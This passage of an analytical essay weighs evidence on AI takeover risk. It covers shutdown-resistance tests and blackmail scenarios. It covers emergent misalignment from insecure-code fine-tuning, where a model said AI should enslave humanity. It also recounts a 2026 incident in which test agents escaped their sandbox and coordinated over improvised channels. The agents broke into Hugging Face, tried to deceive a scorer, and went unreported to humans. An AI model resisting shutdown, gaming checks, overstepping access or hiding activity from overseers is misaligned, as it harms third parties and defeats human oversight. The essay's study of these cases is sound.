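Summerfield and colleagues think none of this research is rigorous enough to show whether current systems scheme. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Her trainers, who had raised her like a child, wrote down the moments that impressed them and didn't work out how often such combinations would occur by chance.

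The psychologist Herb Terrace began as an enthusiast and hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild apes. Then he filmed Nim's sessions and counted the signs. The trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and Nim's 16-sign "sentence" consisted of repeated demands for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published.

The comparison suggests asking how often a model resorts to blackmail, whether it still does so in a version of the story without the convenient email, and what it would do if it were simply continuing a thriller. Summerfield and colleagues also distinguish capability, whether a system can do something, from propensity, whether it tends to. A single transcript of blackmail shows that the model is capable of it but is very weak evidence of a propensity.

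Their criticism seems right about tests built around a story, but it damages claims about motive more than claims about risk. The dispute over Nim concerned an ability he turned out not to have, whereas nobody doubts that language models can write a blackmail note. A model that blackmails someone because the situation resembles a thriller harms the victim just as much. Summerfield and colleagues say they take the danger seriously, and they accept that badly specified rewards and the human schemes described in training data could in principle produce a system that schemes.

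### Shutdown during a maths test

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested AI models for self-preservation, the motive Omohundro had made famous. Each model worked through a series of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a script that switched it off. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Some models did, and Summerfield and colleagues report that they sometimes overwrote the shutdown command even when explicitly told not to.

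Nobody had requested or intended the resistance, but the instructions had asked the model to finish the problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined whether this explained the result. The researchers read the reasoning that one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote out before acting, and found a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main task. When they changed the prompt to say that complying with shutdown took priority over the task, the resistance vanished.

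This is good evidence against a survival instinct in that model, since one clear sentence is unlikely to remove a deep fear of being switched off. The Palisade researchers hadn't claimed to have found such an instinct. But the finding isn't evidence against instrumental convergence. Russell's coffee robot has no survival instinct either, and the maths test is a milder version of the robot's situation, with a few unanswered problems in place of the coffee. The clearer prompt works like LeCun's penalty, and it succeeded because the researchers knew which action to rule out.

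Moving the shutdown to after the last problem would help to separate the two motives. A model whose only goal was to finish the problems would then have no reason to interfere, while one whose goal was to stay on would have as much reason as before.

Not all the models resisted shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that most of the results for twelve of the models could well count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also separates the modest claim that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that future systems will probably do so when the result would be a catastrophe for humanity. A model that carries on with a maths test supports the modest claim. Support for the second claim would require a system that resists a clear order when doing so would cause enormous harm to people, and the maths test involves neither a clear order nor such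 harm.

Fortune (2026) reported on later University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models, which the researchers called "peer preservation". This behaviour is harder to explain in terms of unfinished tasks, because keeping a second system running doesn't obviously help the first do its own job. It became more common when a model knew that other models existed in the scenario. The researchers suggested that the models might be reproducing a human instinct to protect others, learned from human data, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents.

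If the first explanation is right, the models copied this motive from people, which premise 3 does not rule out. But the motive is loyalty, and wanting to protect one's fellows is very different from wanting to rule. That loyalty could matter in a conflict between people and machines, but the study didn't show that the models had started one.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

The clearest experiment on unrequested motives used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Betley and colleagues, who published it as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* in January 2026, trained models on answers containing computer code with security holes. The fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, as intended. But it also gave objectionable answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated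 to code, compared with none for the original model, according to Nature Asia. When asked for philosophical reflections, it said, for example, that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

They also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the prompt presented as educational. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which describes the experiment, notes that neither produced the effect. This is the kind of control condition that Summerfield and colleagues want. Insecure code alone wasn't enough, so the difference seems to lie in what the examples implied about the character giving the answers. The educational examples suggested a teacher explaining a security hole to a student, rather than a saboteur slipping one into a customer's program. One plausible explanation is that the model had learned from human writing what saboteurs are like,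 and that training it to write a saboteur's code brought out the rest of the character.

The hostile answers were a by-product in the biological sense. The training rewarded only insecure code, but contempt for humanity came with it. This is a difficulty for premise 4, because one can't predict what a system will be like from a list of the behaviours its training selected. Of all the results in these experiments, the answer about enslaving humanity also comes closest to domination in content.

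A model that says AI should rule has only given an answer, though. Takeover would also require it to make a plan and to try another approach if somebody blocked the first. About four out of five answers to the selected questions were unobjectionable. Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist who commented on the study for Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours*, said that the broad effect appeared "in some cases". How the behaviour spreads between tasks is still unclear, according to Nature Asia, so nobody can yet say whether training for something more ordinary would do the same.

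### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident happened while OpenAI was testing its models' ability to exploit software flaws, not their motives. The test used a collection of 898 tasks called ExploitGym, and OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to see the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. Some of them got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems that run Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, they obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

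Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributed roughly 5 percent of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved.

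It began when an agent concluded, after hours of work, that its task was impossible and left a note asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. When another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, the first passed on its notes, and the new agent sent out hundreds of work assignments. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with the new agent. The agents settled on words for claiming, pausing and vetoing jobs. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

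Their organisation had limits. One agent announced a plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and took their silence for consent. Others made very confident but wrong predictions about when their machines would restart. Still, nobody had designed this organisation, and METR concluded that it let the agents achieve things that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone.

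### What the agents were after

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the required answer for any task in the test. They didn't just submit it, because they believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject improperly obtained answers. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, but the agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. METR judged that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

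METR had AI models classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
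| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 percent were mainly motivated by the scorer and about 30 percent by solutions or records. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, but on either account the agents were trying to pass a test. None of the motives in the table is a wish for power over people. The 66 agents interested in equipment and passwords fit Bostrom's prediction that resources are useful for almost any goal, and some agents wrote that general capabilities would be useful to the whole group. A defender can correctly reply that wanting a password in order to pass a test isn't a drive, but instrumental convergence doesn't require a drive.

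Many agents volunteered for experiments that could crash their own run or ruin their chance of passing, so that others might learn something. One agent, asked to go ahead with such an experiment, hesitated because it still had budget left, then appears to have decided that the value to the others outweighed this. Many of the volunteers had little to lose, because their budgets were nearly gone or they thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway. Even so, this would be strange behaviour for creatures with a survival instinct. It fits fairly well with Bostrom's remark that a program needn't preserve itself if something else will carry on pursuing its goal.

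The agents treated Hugging Face more or less as a place with something useful in it, and gave little thought to people. They often recognised that the attack went beyond their task, and one wrote that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. One agent refused to join. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because this would be manipulation, but it did not object to the break-in. METR found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, and none that did so. Signs that the agents wanted to deceive humans, and not just automatic checks, were rare and weak.

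This evidence has weaknesses, including some that Summerfield and colleagues had complained about a year earlier. The motives come from the agents' own written reasoning, which can leave out what affected a decision. In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, models often changed their answer because of a hint, but their reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 20 to 30 percent of cases. The investigators relied on AI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, to read more than a thousand very long records, and had no time to check the classification of motives in detail. They couldn't question the main model, and OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report. The inquiry did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

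A hidden motive could therefore have escaped notice, but there is no positive sign of one here or in the blackmail, the maths test or the hostile answers. None of these cases shows a standing drive to dominate. That supports Pinker, Zador and LeCun, who had denied that intelligence brings such a drive. Their argument is less reassuring than they meant it to be, because hundreds of agents carried out a serious attack without showing one. Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, called the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last, in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence.

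### What the training had rewarded

The agents' training helps explain their behaviour. OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that it had rewarded cheating for some time. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly and was rewarded. Another agent had to make a post on a practice website show a particular time, but the page had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. Such cheating became more common as training went on, and in one training run so did probing the surrounding systems.

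OpenAI also trains its models to work together through an official tool, and believes that they generalised from this to using improvised channels. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to, rose sharply. Agents that used an improvised channel sometimes did better, and training then reinforced the habit.

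OpenAI describes the agents' actions as "unintended" and as a by-product of their attempts to solve the tasks. "Unintended" is accurate, but "by-product" is only partly right in the biologists' sense. Training had rewarded agents for getting past restrictions when the permitted route failed, so it directly selected for this behaviour, although nobody wanted it. Premise 4 still holds for a desire to rule, but no longer for breaking out of confinement and obtaining unauthorised access, which a takeover would very probably involve.

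The circumstances mattered a great deal as well. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. That is 22 percent of the collection, but these tasks made up 93 percent of those the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join in. OpenAI calls the whole affair an outlier that required impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents. It also found that the tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions it gives to models in its ordinary products.

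A hundredfold reduction is large, and it shows that the behaviour depends on context in a way that an animal's instincts mostly don't. The remaining rate of misbehaviour depends on the original rate. If an agent misbehaved in one run out of ten under the bare instructions, it would still do so in about one run in 1,000 under the better ones. OpenAI also has an obvious interest in calling the incident unusual. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic had reported agents escaping from test environments to cheat. METR has asked companies to investigate the motives behind the most serious cases and how training produced those motives, information that both sides of the argument lack.

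### Long tasks, on purpose

Premise 1 combines a motive with a long, coordinated course of action, and developers are working hard to make models capable of the second. OpenAI calls models that persist for long periods "crucial for solving complex tasks", and says in the same report that it trains its leading models to divide up work and exchange information. As Grace predicted of developers, OpenAI wants its models to finish difficult jobs for customers, not to take over.

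METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its 2026 figures are about three and a half minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in 2023), roughly three hours for GPT-5 (2025), and at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (2026). METR regards its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. In a June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) noted that agents could complete some tasks that would take people weeks.

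A 50% chance of finishing 16 hours of work is still far from the ability to run a months-long campaign against people who resist. A plan made of ten such stretches in a row, which fails if any one of them fails, would succeed once in 1,024 attempts, the same odds as for Yudkowsky's ten genes. But a system that notices a failed step can try it again, and several hundred agents can try it at once. The Hugging Face agents did both. For the competence half of the argument, then, the claim that nobody will design it in has turned out to be wrong.

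### Whether failures become less coherent

A more hopeful reading of the same trend is that systems working for longer will go wrong in a muddle and not in pursuit of anything. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) offers a way to measure this. It splits a system's errors into a consistent part and an erratic part:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

If the right answer is 0, a system that always answers 3 has a squared error of 9, all of it due to bias. A system that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half has the same squared error, but all of it is due to variance, because its answers average to 0. The paper calls the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". A system with a wrong goal would resemble the first system, while failures of the second kind are more like industrial accidents.

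The paper found that models' errors became more incoherent the longer they spent reasoning and acting. In an artificial test environment, variance came to dominate as models grew larger. The paper's name comes from an earlier suggestion that more intelligent entities, including people, are harder to describe as pursuing any single goal. If that holds for future systems, it weakens the idea of a superintelligence that directs everything towards one goal. It also supports the adaptation argument, because a takeover needs many actions that work towards the same end.

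However, incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while bias, the dangerous part, stays the same. If the squared bias and the variance are both 4, incoherence is 50 percent. Tripling the variance raises incoherence to 75 percent, but the system still leans just as far in the wrong direction. A group of agents can also be much more coherent than its members. If 100 agents each have a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 9, each is 90 percent incoherent. If they make independent errors and the group acts on their average, the variance falls to 0.09 while the bias doesn't change, so the group is only about 8 percent incoherent.

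Real agents don't average their opinions so neatly, and those on the message board spread some of each other's mistakes. The incident partly fits the theory, because the agents were somewhat incoherent individually. They put days of effort into deception meant to get past a check that didn't exist, and according to METR, many had no clear idea how the attack would help them. But several hundred of them still worked towards the same end for days, and together they got into Hugging Face.

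### Noticing and correcting

Boudry's distinction between lasting drives and narrow targets describes the Hugging Face agents well. Their target was to pass a test, and it ended with the test. LeCun's claim that a threat to humanity's existence needs explicit design fits the incident less well, because nobody designed the coordinated attack, though it was nothing like a threat on that scale.

Much of the defenders' confidence came to depend on engineers, whom Brooks and LeCun expected to notice and correct faults. The weeks before the break-in, which OpenAI has described candidly, are a small test of this. Annoying machines did appear first, as Brooks had expected. Agents were leaving each other messages in May, and an internal team noticed some of this at the time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an earlier run of the same test, and the staff on call advised that there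 was no need to stop it. On 5 July engineers took an internal service offline after the agents had overloaded it, and over that day and the next they closed the routes the agents had used.

The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave messages. OpenAI did not link its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

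People noticed and the damage was limited, roughly as Brooks and LeCun had predicted. But the engineers had fixed only the service, and the agents still tended to look for workarounds. In 2019, Mallah had raised much the same problem with LeCun's penalties.
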